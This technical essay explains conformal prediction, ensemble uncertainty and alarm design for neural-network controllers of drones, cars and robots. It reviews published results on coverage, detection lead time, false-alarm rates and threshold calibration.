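Conformal prediction can add an interval to any trained model without assuming a shape for its errors. The engineer runs the model on held-out data and sorts the sizes of its errors. With N errors and a permitted miss rate α, the half-width of the interval is the error of rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 errors and a 95% target, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 6 degrees per second and the network predicts a pitch rate of 40, the interval runs from 34 to 46.

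If the new error resembles the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked together. The interval contains the new observation if its error is among the 95 smallest, so the guaranteed probability is 95/100. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, state the condition that the errors resemble each other as exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new data is equally probable. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors, because with 18 the formula requires the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist. Once the engineer has the half-width, computing each interval takes one addition and one subtraction.

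This basic version, split conformal prediction, gives the same width at every input, so its width cannot serve as a warning. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose width varies. The method starts with learned lower and upper bounds that depend on the input, and measures how far each held-out observation falls outside them, counting the distance as negative if the observation falls inside. It then moves both bounds outward by the distance at the required rank. Any change in width from one input to another comes from the learned bounds.

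The 95% is also an average over all conditions. For example, a drone might hover 90% of the time, with 99% coverage, and make hard turns the other 10%, with 59% coverage. Its overall coverage would be 95%, but the interval would be least reliable in the turns, where a warning is most likely to be needed.

### Conformal intervals after the plant changes

Suppose the motors wear after the engineer has collected the 99 errors. The drone then responds more slowly than the model predicts, so new errors tend to rank near the top of the list. A new error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the list, so the counting argument fails, but the interval stays the same width. Zhou and colleagues note that control data can violate exchangeability even without damage.

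Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method adjusts the miss rate used in the rank formula after every observation:

α(k+1) = α(k) + γ(α − miss(k)).

Here α is the fixed target miss rate, miss(k) is 1 if the latest observation fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, set at 0.005. With a 5% target, each miss lowers α(k) by 0.00475 and each success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes undo one miss. A lower α(k) gives a higher rank and a wider interval. If the half-width starts at the 95th smallest of 99 errors, one miss moves it to the 96th, five in a row to the 98th and eight to the 99th. After nine, the rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the interval has to include every possible value.

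The width of an adaptive interval therefore reflects past errors. It responds to worn motors at familiar tilts, which a fixed ensemble would miss, but only after the predictions have gone wrong. An engineer could get the same information sooner by monitoring the errors themselves. If the stored errors all come from the healthy drone, the width is also a crude measure, because it cannot exceed the largest stored error without becoming infinite. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly updating the stored errors from recent observations.

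The adaptive method's guarantee holds however the plant changes, but it concerns a long-run average. Over T observations, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT),

which is 191/T for the values above. Bringing this below one percentage point takes 19,100 observations, or 38 seconds at 500 a second, by which time a drone with failing motors may have crashed. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. A larger γ speeds up the response but makes the width fluctuate more.

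Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on share-price volatility, with a 90% coverage target. They chose four shares because the fixed method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% on these shares. This is a fair test of slow adaptation, but it provides little evidence about warnings that must arrive within a second.

### Accuracy near and far from the training data

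Methods can compare quite differently when the data differ from the training set. *UQ-SHRED* (2026) compared several on simulated data from a rotating detonation engine, using networks that reconstruct the engine's state from a few sensors. One test run started close to the training run's conditions and another started further away. The table gives each method's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated and actual coverage.

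| Method | Error, nearer run | Error, further run | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network that outputs its own variance | 3.8 | 18.1 | 1 |
| Learned bounds with conformal correction | 3.6 | 14.9 | 1 |
| Dropout at run time | 5.5 | 12.3 | 1 |
| Bayesian estimate, last layer only | 14.8 | 10.7 | 1 |
| Split conformal prediction | 3.6 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Ensemble | 13.4 | 7.0 | 10 |

An engineer who checked only the nearer run might have chosen the single network that outputs its own variance, which had the largest error on the further run. The ensemble had nearly the largest error on the nearer run but the smallest of these six methods on the further one. The new method in *UQ-SHRED* did better still on the further run, with an error of 4.0. These results come from two runs of one system, which differed in their starting conditions but not in how the engine behaved. Still, they show that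 good coverage on familiar data is weak evidence of good coverage on unfamiliar data.

### Prediction intervals for a drone's aerodynamics

Van Beers and de Visser ran the most direct test of these intervals on a flying machine. They modelled the aerodynamic forces and turning moments on a quadrotor using the bootstrap, the quality-driven method and a polynomial baseline, each with a 95% interval. Both neural methods used ten networks, each with a single hidden layer of 20 units. The polynomial's interval came from the general form of the straight-line formula given earlier.

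They first checked the intervals in a detailed simulation, which let them control the noise. They trained the models on one set of manoeuvres and tested them on others with different amplitudes, frequencies and combinations of axes. They repeated the test flights with 1,000 samples of random noise. The polynomial, bootstrap and quality-driven intervals all contained at least 96.5% of the simulated measurements for every force and moment.

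The intervals were mostly similar in width too, at roughly 4% to 8% of the range of the data. The exception was the polynomial's interval for vertical force, which averaged 22% of the range, compared with 6% and 7% for the neural methods. The polynomial fitted that force badly, so its interval had to be wide. A wide interval can therefore come from a poor choice of model, even in conditions that the training data cover well. Van Beers and de Visser preferred the bootstrap to the quality-driven networks, partly because it works with an ensemble that an engineer has already trained. They suggest that longer training might have improved the quality-driven networks.

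For the real flights, a pilot flew a 433-gram drone in an indoor arena and then in a wind tunnel at wind speeds of 5, 8, 10 and 14 metres per second. The models covered forward force, vertical force and pitching moment, because the pilot could safely vary only these in the tunnel. Van Beers and de Visser trained the models on speeds up to 10 metres per second but left out the wind-tunnel flights at 8. The flights at 8 therefore tested interpolation between training speeds, and those at 14 tested extrapolation beyond them.

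| Output and method | Coverage at 10 m/s (trained) | Coverage at 8 m/s | Coverage at 14 m/s | Width at 10 m/s | Width at 8 m/s | Width at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward force, bootstrap | 98% | 97% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| Forward force, quality-driven | 98% | 97% | 97% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Forward force, polynomial | 95% | 96% | 89% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Vertical force, bootstrap | 98% | 98% | 39% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
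| Vertical force, quality-driven | 98% | 98% | 33% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Vertical force, polynomial | 96% | 98% | 76% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pitching moment, bootstrap | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Pitching moment, quality-driven | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pitching moment, polynomial | 97% | 97% | 99% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

(Widths are in newtons for the forces and newton-metres for the moment.)

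The neural network intervals changed as an alarm for unfamiliar conditions requires, narrowing slightly at 8 metres per second and widening by between a quarter and a half at 14. The polynomial's intervals hardly changed because, as in the one-weight example, the part of the variance that depends on the input was tiny compared with the noise part. For vertical force, the input-dependent part accounted for about 0.05% of the interval's width.

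The vertical-force results show that the interval's width is not a reliable measure of error. The bootstrap interval widened by 42% for forward force and 45% for vertical force, but it still covered 97% of the forward-force measurements and only 39% of the vertical-force ones. If the vertical-force errors were normally distributed around zero, the interval would have needed to be nearly four times as wide to reach its intended coverage. Van Beers and de Visser attribute the failure to the inputs that matter for vertical force, which changed most at high speed because the rotors worked harder and the drone pitched further forward.

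The polynomial's narrower interval contained 76% of the same measurements, so its predictions must have been more accurate. The ensemble would still have given a better warning of unfamiliar conditions, even though the polynomial would have predicted better in them.

The study didn't test the link between uncertainty and stability, because it didn't measure the drone's stability margin at any speed. It also didn't include flights at familiar speeds with worn motors or a damaged propeller. The candidate inputs included the rotor speeds, so a damaged propeller that had to spin faster might have produced unfamiliar combinations of inputs and a wider interval.

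### Ensembles under changed dynamics

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to control something by trial and reward, have begun to test how well such signals detect faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used LunarLander, a simulation in which a network fires a small spacecraft's engines to land it. They fitted eight detectors to 30 fault-free landings. They then ran 20 landings for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through the allotted time.

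One detector measured the disagreement among an ensemble of learned models. Another, also built on an ensemble, measured prediction error, the distance between the actual next state and the closest of the models' sampled predictions. Mittag and colleagues scored each detector by how often its reading after a fault was higher than a fault-free reading from the same moment of a landing. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the nine faults, disagreement scored 0.72 and prediction error scored 0.87. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the readings after a fault, disagreement also flagged 64% of the fault-free readings, and prediction error flagged 38%.

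This agrees with the argument that a change in the plant appears first in the errors, but disagreement raised the alarm sooner. It took 132 steps on average, while prediction error took 272 of the 334 steps available. Mittag and colleagues attribute the later alarm to the threshold for prediction error, which they had set at the highest value seen on held-out fault-free data. A signal can separate faulty from healthy readings well and still give a late alarm if its threshold is too high.

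Small changes were hard to detect even from prediction error. When a fault made each step's change in the spacecraft's state 15% larger than normal, the score was only 0.61. It rose to 0.83 at 60% and 0.93 at 120%. A closed loop with a small stability margin might become unstable well before a change of that size.

Every detector had difficulty with delayed sensor readings, and the best score was 0.70. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to the recordings afterwards, so it never affected the controller and could not have destabilised the landing. None of their scores measure how well a detector warns of loss of control, because the labels mark when each fault began. They tested one trained controller on one task and present the results mainly as a demonstration of the benchmark.

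Disagreement and prediction error both tended to rise late in Mittag and colleagues' fault-free landings. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same tendency in learned models generally, especially near the end of a run or on contact with an object. Testing an alarm on recordings of crashes can therefore mislead, because a comparison of readings before and after the fault would count this ordinary rise as a response to the fault. This inflated the score most for a detector that measured how quickly nearby paths diverge, the closest of the eight to a measure of instability. It scored 0.90 in a comparison of readings before and after the fault, and 0.54 in a comparison of readings from the same moments.

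Ensembles may also disagree too rarely to be useful. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) used the variance among five learned models to filter out unreliable predictions for a simulated running robot. Fewer than 5% of actions exceeded the threshold, and the filter brought no noticeable improvement. The paper suggests that the models may have already predicted unfamiliar actions well enough, or that five networks may have been too few to capture the uncertainty. These explanations call for opposite responses from an engineer, who can distinguish them only by comparing the variance with the actual prediction errors.

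### Checks before building an alarm

An engineer should first measure coverage separately for each flight condition, such as hover, fast forward flight and hard turns, because a good average can hide poor coverage in one of them. With 100 independent readings and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a result of 92% is no cause for concern. But 100 consecutive readings at 500 a second span only a fifth of a second and may all come from the same gust, so they may not be independent. Comparing whole flights shows more accurately how much the coverage varies.

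Intervals can have correct coverage while their width is useless for an alarm, as with split conformal prediction. The next check is therefore to sort the test readings into groups by interval width and calculate the typical error in each group, which should rise with the width. Error and width may both rise with speed or time since take-off, so the engineer should repeat the comparison within one flight condition and at matched times. The engineer should also check each output separately. For example, Van Beers and de Visser's forward and vertical forces would look equally trustworthy by their widths alone.

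The remaining check uses data left out of training. Van Beers and de Visser left out a middle speed and the highest speed, which tests whether the intervals stay narrow when the network interpolates and widen when it extrapolates. For a stability warning, the engineer should also leave out a change in the plant, such as flights at ordinary speeds with slower motors or a trimmed propeller. If coverage falls in those flights while the interval width stays the same, the estimate does not detect the fault. The engineer can then give the network a short history of commands and responses, or monitor its prediction errors alongside the width, and run the same flights again.

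## Setting the alarm

Uncertainty fluctuates from one reading to the next even in ordinary flight, so an engineer needs a rule for which rises should trigger an alarm. The engineer chooses which uncertainty to monitor, scales and smooths it, and sets a threshold, then decides how long readings must stay beyond it to trigger the alarm and when the alarm should clear. Each step can reduce false alarms, but several also delay the alarm, which leaves less warning before instability.

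Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, chose the alarm settings by hand for a simulated racing car. They trained a Bayesian network on one track to copy a conventional steering controller. On new tracks, they divided the standard deviation of the network's possible steering commands by their mean. If this ratio stayed outside ±3 for 50 consecutive simulation steps (100 milliseconds), a human driver took over. The network regained control once the ratio had stayed within ±3 for 50 steps. The driver took over at one hairpin on one twisting track and at several on another. The study does not report lead times, missed failures or false alarms, so it is unclear whether the handovers prevented any crashes.

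### Lead time, detections and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of flights with a loss of control in which the alarm sounded at least the required lead time before control was lost. The false-alarm rate is either the share of ordinary flights with at least one alarm or the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary flight. An average of 0.05 false alarms per 20-minute flight equals 0.15 per hour.

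Counting false alarms per reading can make a useless alarm look good. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) counts an event as detected if the alarm sounds at least once within a set window, and compares each detector with one that sounds at random, ignoring the data. Suppose a random alarm has a 1% chance of sounding at each reading, with 50 readings a second. With a two-second window, it would count as detecting 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of events, but it would also sound about 600 times in an ordinary 20-minute flight.

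A long lead time does not help if the system is already beyond recovery when the alarm sounds. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) returned simulated robot arms to saved moments in failed runs and tried a scripted recovery from each. In 33 of 66 failed runs, there was a moment when the recovery had at least an estimated 50% chance of success. The last such moment came at step 64 of 220 in the median run. One monitor, which measured how long the arm had gone without moving much, sounded the alarm in failed runs at step 133 on average. That was 87 steps before the end of the run, but usually too late for the recovery to work.

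### Choosing and scaling the signal

Model variance is usually a more sensitive signal than total variance. Suppose the noise variance is 25 and the model variance is normally 1, so the total is 26. An alarm that monitors only model variance and is set at 1.5 times the normal level sounds when model variance reaches 1.5. If the alarm monitors the total instead, it doesn't sound until model variance reaches 14, so it gives less warning time. Total variance is a better choice if stronger disturbances are themselves the danger and the network estimates how the noise changes.

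Even model variance can be high when nothing is wrong, if a task has several good solutions. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Its possible commands differ widely, although either route would work. They measure entropy instead, which stays low when the commands fall into a few tight groups. A drone levelling itself has roughly one right command at each moment, so variance is less misleading there.

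If the network has several outputs, such as roll, pitch and yaw commands, averaging their uncertainties can hide a problem in one of them. If three uncertainties are equal and one rises fivefold, the average rises only 2.3-fold. Monitoring the largest value avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely. If three independent outputs each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate would be about 14%, so the engineer should set the threshold using the false-alarm rate of the largest value.

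Before comparing outputs, the engineer has to put them on a common scale, and Kumari and colleagues' ratio shows how this scaling can go wrong. If the commands have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio is 5 when the mean command is 0.01 and 0.17 when it is 0.3. The ratio can therefore indicate high uncertainty when the car is driving straight and low uncertainty in a turn, even though the commands vary just as much in both. At this standard deviation, the ratio exceeds 3 whenever the mean command is within about 0.017 of zero.

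The ratio can also stay low when the commands disagree widely. If all possible commands lie between −1 and 1, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(1 − mean²), so the ratio cannot reach 3 once the mean is beyond about 0.32 in either direction. The alarm could therefore never sound in a turn that needed more than a third of full steering.

Kumari and colleagues' formula also multiplies the ratio by 100, so it is unclear what "3" means. If it means 3%, even the 0.17 in the turn would count as 17 and set off the alarm. They report handovers only at hairpins, so the problem on straights may not have arisen on their tracks, perhaps because the commands hardly varied there.

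A safer scale divides the standard deviation by its typical value in normal driving under the same conditions. If that value is 0.04 on straights and 0.1 in hard turns, a standard deviation of 0.05 on a straight scores 1.25, and 0.3 in a turn scores 3. This doesn't reduce lead time as long as the typical values stay fixed. If the engineer keeps updating them from recent readings, a slow rise in uncertainty also raises the typical values and may never set off the alarm.

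### Smoothing

Averaging the latest 25 readings reduces random fluctuation fivefold if the readings are independent, and by less if one gust affects many of them. If uncertainty jumps to a new level and the threshold lies halfway to it, the average crosses the threshold after about 13 readings. At 500 readings a second, this delays the alarm by about 25 milliseconds.

Römer and colleagues compared three amounts of smoothing on robot tasks such as stacking blocks. An alarm based on single readings flagged most of the successful runs. Summing readings over a short sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Summing all readings since the start of the run detected failures much later, and worked mainly because failed runs lasted longer than successful ones.

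Some engineers take the largest reading in a window instead of the average. This keeps a brief warning from being diluted, but it also lets through brief false spikes, so the threshold has to allow for the largest spikes in normal operation.

### Setting the threshold from normal operation

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used window maxima and set the threshold from data. Their simulated car steered from camera images, and they measured the variance of its steering commands without dividing by the mean. They recorded the maxima in normal, sunny driving, fitted a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive values) and set the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99.9th. They tested the threshold on 265 occasions when the car left the road because of bad weather, bad light or changes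 the researchers had deliberately made to impair the network.

| Method | Failures flagged 1, 2 and 3 s ahead | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 98%, 95%, 83% | 39%, 38%, 34% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 97%, 84% | 81%, 81%, 71% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 99%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 89% |

These are good results from the same kind of signal that Kumari and colleagues used. They are probably somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each method at the percentile that worked best on these same failures. Leaving the road is also a broader kind of failure than instability of the steering loop.

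To control the false-alarm rate per flight, the engineer can take the highest reading from each ordinary flight and apply the conformal rank rule to those maxima. Setting the threshold at a percentile of individual readings or short windows does not control that rate. At 500 readings a second, a 20-minute flight has 600,000 readings, so even a threshold that one ordinary reading in 100,000 exceeds is crossed six times per flight on average.

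*ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for machines that wear out, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. Thresholds set from individual windows gave an average rate of 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed. Thresholds set from whole machine histories gave rates between 2.1% and 3.4% when the new machines resembled those used to set the thresholds.

This approach needs many flights. With N flights, the lowest false-alarm rate the rule can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), which is 17% for five flights. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) ran into this limit on a real robot, where five runs were too few to guarantee its target rate of 10%.

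For a threshold to keep its false-alarm rate, new flights must also resemble the ones used to set it. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, thresholds chosen for 5% false alarms gave about 7% on new runs for one monitor and 26.5% for another.

If uncertainty normally rises during a manoeuvre or towards the end of a flight, a constant threshold has to sit above the highest normal level, so the alarm will be late when uncertainty is normally lower. A threshold that varies with time can follow the normal rise. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes the average signal at each moment from half of the successful runs, then uses the largest deviations in the other half to decide how far above that average to set the threshold. This suits a manoeuvre with a fixed schedule better than free flight, where an aircraft may be hovering at a given moment in one flight and turning hard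 at the same moment in another.

Updating the threshold during service can correct for gradual changes, but updating it after failed runs makes the alarm miss more failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compared two update rules in simulation. With updates only after successful runs, the alarm flagged 94% of failing runs and had an 8% false-alarm rate. With updates after every run, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the alarm flagged only 29% of failing runs.

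### Setting the threshold from dangerous flights

A threshold set from normal flights can limit false alarms, but those flights cannot show how many dangerous flights the alarm will miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) instead sets its threshold from simulated dangerous flights. In its example, a test pilot flies an aircraft whose response to its controls is only roughly known. The pilot performs a rudder doublet, holding the rudder input for one second in one direction and then one second in the other. The aircraft counts as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds beforehand.

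Feldman and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe flights. From the three latest readings, 0.05 seconds apart, a linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor scores this prediction as

squared distance to the nearest unsafe example − squared distance to the nearest safe example.

A low score means danger. The conformal rank rule sets the threshold from the 50 unsafe flights, each scored in the same way 0.25 seconds before it became unsafe. For a permitted miss rate of 10%, the rank is 51 × 0.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the 46th lowest score. The lowest miss rate the rule can guarantee with 50 flights is 1/51, or about 2%.

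They built the monitor from ten separate sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The measured miss rate stayed below each permitted rate, and the share of safe flights without an alarm remained good throughout the range. On that second measure, the monitor beat three of four simpler alternatives, including one based on current sideways acceleration, but it did not beat a threshold on predicted sideways acceleration. Forecasting may therefore be enough when an engineer knows which quantity must stay within a limit.

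Unlike the steering rule, this threshold has a stated miss rate and lead time. Both figures depend on the real aircraft resembling the simulated ones. The lead time is also short for a human pilot, at just over half the drone forecaster's average.

An engineer could apply the same calibration to a neural network's uncertainty, although Feldman and colleagues did not use that signal. For example, the engineer could simulate 50 losses of control, record the uncertainty 0.25 seconds before each, and set a threshold that 46 of the 50 readings reach. The miss-rate guarantee would hold even if uncertainty were unrelated to stability, but the threshold would then be so low that about 90% of comparable ordinary readings would also reach it. A low miss rate is therefore evidence for the warning only if the false-alarm rate is also low.

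Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that misses may cluster even when the guarantee holds. A 5% miss rate is reassuring to one driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with many vehicles could see several misses together if the vehicles meet the same conditions.

### Persistence and reset

A persistence rule sounds the alarm only if several readings in a row exceed the threshold. The steering rule's 50 steps take at least 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels 2.7 metres. For a drone with 0.44 seconds of lead time, the same wait would use up nearly a quarter of it.

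The wait can be much longer if readings fluctuate around the threshold, because a single reading below it restarts the count. If each reading independently exceeds the threshold with probability q, the average wait for n in a row is

(1 − qⁿ)/(qⁿ(1 − q)) readings.

For n = 50, this is 65 readings (0.13 seconds at 2 milliseconds each) when q is 0.99, but 1,930 readings (3.9 seconds) when q is 0.9. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) derive a more general formula in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, but they also assume independent readings. Readings 2 milliseconds apart are usually similar, so long waits are less likely, but 50 in a row may come from a single gust.

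When there is time to wait, sounding an alarm only if the warning persists can reduce the number of alarms substantially, as it has in hospitals. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in an intensive care unit, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In a trauma unit, a 2-second delay cut alarms by 25% and a 5-second delay cut them by 49%.

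*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on alarms in business processes, recommends tuning the threshold and the delay together. A lower threshold with a longer delay may have the same false-alarm rate as a higher threshold with no delay, and the engineer can then choose whichever gives more lead time on test flights.

The alarm can also accumulate evidence without restarting the count. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiply one factor from each reading. The factor is above 1 when the reading suggests a problem and below 1 when it suggests normal operation. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm sounds when the product reaches 20. Ten factors of 1.35 are enough, as are 102 factors of 1.03, so a strong signal sets off the alarm quickly and a weak one does so if it persists. One normal reading lowers the product only slightly.

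The 5% limit holds over a whole run of any length if, in normal operation, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that has already happened. Cao and colleagues build their factors from a learned safety function that should not rise on average. An engineer using network uncertainty would have to build factors that meet this condition, which is hard when one high reading makes the next more likely.

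The alarm also needs a rule for clearing. If it clears at the same threshold that raised it, a reading that hovers there turns it on and off repeatedly. Adnan and colleagues describe two remedies, a lower threshold for clearing and a required number of readings below it. The steering rule requires a number of readings but has no lower threshold, so control could pass back and forth as the ratio moves between 2.9 and 3.1. Clearing at 2 instead of 3 would make this less likely without delaying the first alarm, although the human driver would stay in control longer.

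### When instability is rare

Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 comes close to instability, and an alarm detects 95% of those flights and sounds falsely in 5% of the others. In 100,000 flights, the alarm sounds in 95 of the 100 that come close to instability and in 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if all 100 flights were caught, only about 2% of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, an engineer would have to see about 3,150 ordinary flights without a false alarm. Failures were common in Grewal and colleagues' test, so by the same arithmetic, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct on a car that seldom left the road.

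An alarm that is right 2% of the time may still be worth acting on. Each correct alarm here comes with about 53 false ones, so responding is justified if failing to prevent a loss of control is more than 53 times as bad as responding unnecessarily. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests weighing the two errors this way and gives the example of a missed collision that is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the engineer should ignore this alarm. The ratio would be much higher for a passenger aircraft, though the crew might stop trusting an alarm that was nearly always wrong.

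False alarms can outweigh the benefits of a monitor even when failures are common. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, about 14% of runs failed, and each alarm led to a stop and restart. Stopping a failing run early saved only a little time, while each false alarm forced a restart and a new attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it gave false alarms in more than about 3% of successful runs. For the monitor based on lack of movement, the limit was 1%, and its actual rate was 7%.

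### Combining uncertainty with other measures

A large tracking error, the gap between the commanded and actual motion, shows that the controller is already performing poorly. A rise in an oscillation measure, such as lag-1 autocorrelation or the height of the largest spectral peak, shows that disturbances are taking longer to die out. Uncertainty is most likely to add information when unfamiliar conditions make a network's commands unreliable before either measure rises. It adds least when worn motors weaken the closed loop at familiar tilts.

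The alarm can require both signals or accept either. Suppose two signals each detect 95% of dangerous flights and give false alarms in 5% of ordinary ones, independently of each other. Requiring both gives 90% detection and 0.25% false alarms. If 1 flight in 1,000 is dangerous, 27% of alarms are then correct, compared with 2% for one signal alone. Accepting either gives nearly 100% detection but about 10% false alarms. In practice the gain from requiring both is smaller, because a gust can raise both signals at once.

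Römer and colleagues tested both options with two signals, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for uncertain actions. With a constant threshold for each signal, an alarm that required both signals caught 59% of failures and went off falsely in 13% of successful runs. An alarm that accepted either signal caught 93% of failures but went off falsely in 57% of successful runs. It also went off earlier, on average 20% of the way through the allotted time instead of 45%.

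Requiring both high uncertainty and oscillation would be a mistake for the worn motors, since uncertainty might never rise. An engineer who expects such faults should let oscillation above a strict threshold trigger the alarm on its own, and require high uncertainty as well only when the oscillation is weaker.

To find out whether uncertainty improves detection, the engineer should build the best possible alarm from tracking error and oscillation alone, then a second that also uses uncertainty. Both should have the same false-alarm rate per flight, since otherwise the second could detect more just by sounding more often. The engineer then compares them on new flights, counting only alarms with enough lead time. For example, the two alarms might disagree on six dangerous flights, with the second right on all six. If the alarms were equally good, one or the other would be right on all six about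 3% of the time.

Another check is to swap the uncertainty readings between flights with the same manoeuvre and similar tracking errors. If the alarm works just as well after the swap, the uncertainty added no information beyond the tracking error. The ensemble of linear controllers described earlier would fail this check, because its variance was the squared deviation multiplied by a constant.

The comparison should include a plain timer too. All the failures in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' runs ended at the time limit, so elapsed time alone identified them perfectly. A rule that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 had a far smaller penalty than the monitor based on lack of movement. They also tested the spread among eight commands sampled from one robot's network, and the jerkiness of the commands. Acting on either signal was worse than ignoring every alarm, by an estimated 0.024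 restarts per completed task for the spread and 0.070 for the jerkiness.

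## Testing the alarm in simulation

In a simulator, an engineer can bring a plant close to instability hundreds of times and calculate its stability margin, or distance from instability, each time. This makes it easy to test whether an uncertainty alarm responds to the margin itself or only to things that often change with it, such as unfamiliar conditions and large commands. Few published tests could separate these possibilities, because most did not measure the margin.

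### A test the alarm could fail

The engineer first finds the stability limit without using the network's uncertainty. If the network's weights are fixed, a standard calculation gives how fast small disturbances die away at each setting of the plant. If the equations are too complicated for that, the engineer can give the simulated plant a small push at each setting and check whether the swings shrink. If the network learns during operation, the loop changes as it learns, so the engineer has to copy the simulation at the moment of interest, with the current weights, and push the copy.

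The next step is to move the plant towards the limit in stages, by adding delay, introducing a gain error or damaging a part. The engineer should measure the margin at every stage, because worse damage does not always mean worse control. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) simulated a car with faulty steering and motors. Its controller sometimes kept closer to the planned path when the faults were more severe.

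At each stage, some runs should stay within the conditions the network trained on and others should leave them. The delayed loop from earlier, x(k+1) = x(k) − g x(k−1) + noise, shows why. It becomes unstable at g = 1. Suppose an ensemble has trained on values of x between −10σ and 10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The controller holds x near 0 in the familiar runs and near 20σ in the unfamiliar ones. This difference does not affect the loop's stability. The table shows what the engineer would measure, calculated from the equation.

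| Run | Gain increase that would destabilise the loop | Readings outside the training range | Tracking error (standard deviation) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Lag-6 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, g = 0.5 | 100% | almost none | 1.5σ | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Unfamiliar, g = 0.5 | 100% | almost all | 1.5σ | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Familiar, g = 0.9 | 11% | 0.02% | 2.7σ | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Familiar, g = 0.98 | 2% | 9% | 5.8σ | 0.51 | 0.94 |
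| Unfamiliar, g = 0.98 | 2% | 96% | 5.8σ | 0.51 | 0.94 |

If the ensemble disagrees mainly outside its training range, its uncertainty is high in the safe but unfamiliar run at g = 0.5 and low in the familiar run at g = 0.9, which is close to the limit. But an engineer who did only the runs in the top and bottom rows would see the share of unfamiliar readings rise from almost none to 96%, and might conclude that uncertainty was an excellent warning of instability.

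The tracking error does better here, because it grows with g and is unaffected by the change of target. The lag-1 autocorrelation falls as the loop nears its limit, but the autocorrelation at a lag of six samples, about one full oscillation, rises from about zero to 0.94. A fair comparison requires tuning the other measures in this way, since uncertainty could otherwise look better only because the alternative was badly chosen.

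Tuning also involves choosing a signal and removing its slow changes. In 2025, van Beers and colleagues recommended signals that pass from the controller to the plant, such as a drone's rotor speeds. In 2026, van Beers and colleagues combined the four rotor speeds into one difference for each axis, such as front rotors versus rear rotors for pitch. They subtracted a moving average from each difference to remove slow changes, then computed the lag-1 autocorrelation over a sliding window. In one example, the average covered 10 readings and the window covered 300.

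Those settings suit a fast drone. If an aircraft oscillates in pitch at 2 radians per second and its sensors take 50 readings a second, subtracting a 10-reading average removes about four-fifths of the oscillation the engineer wants to measure. Van Beers and colleagues also found that the autocorrelation alone gave too many false alarms, so their detector compares recent values with those from healthy flights.

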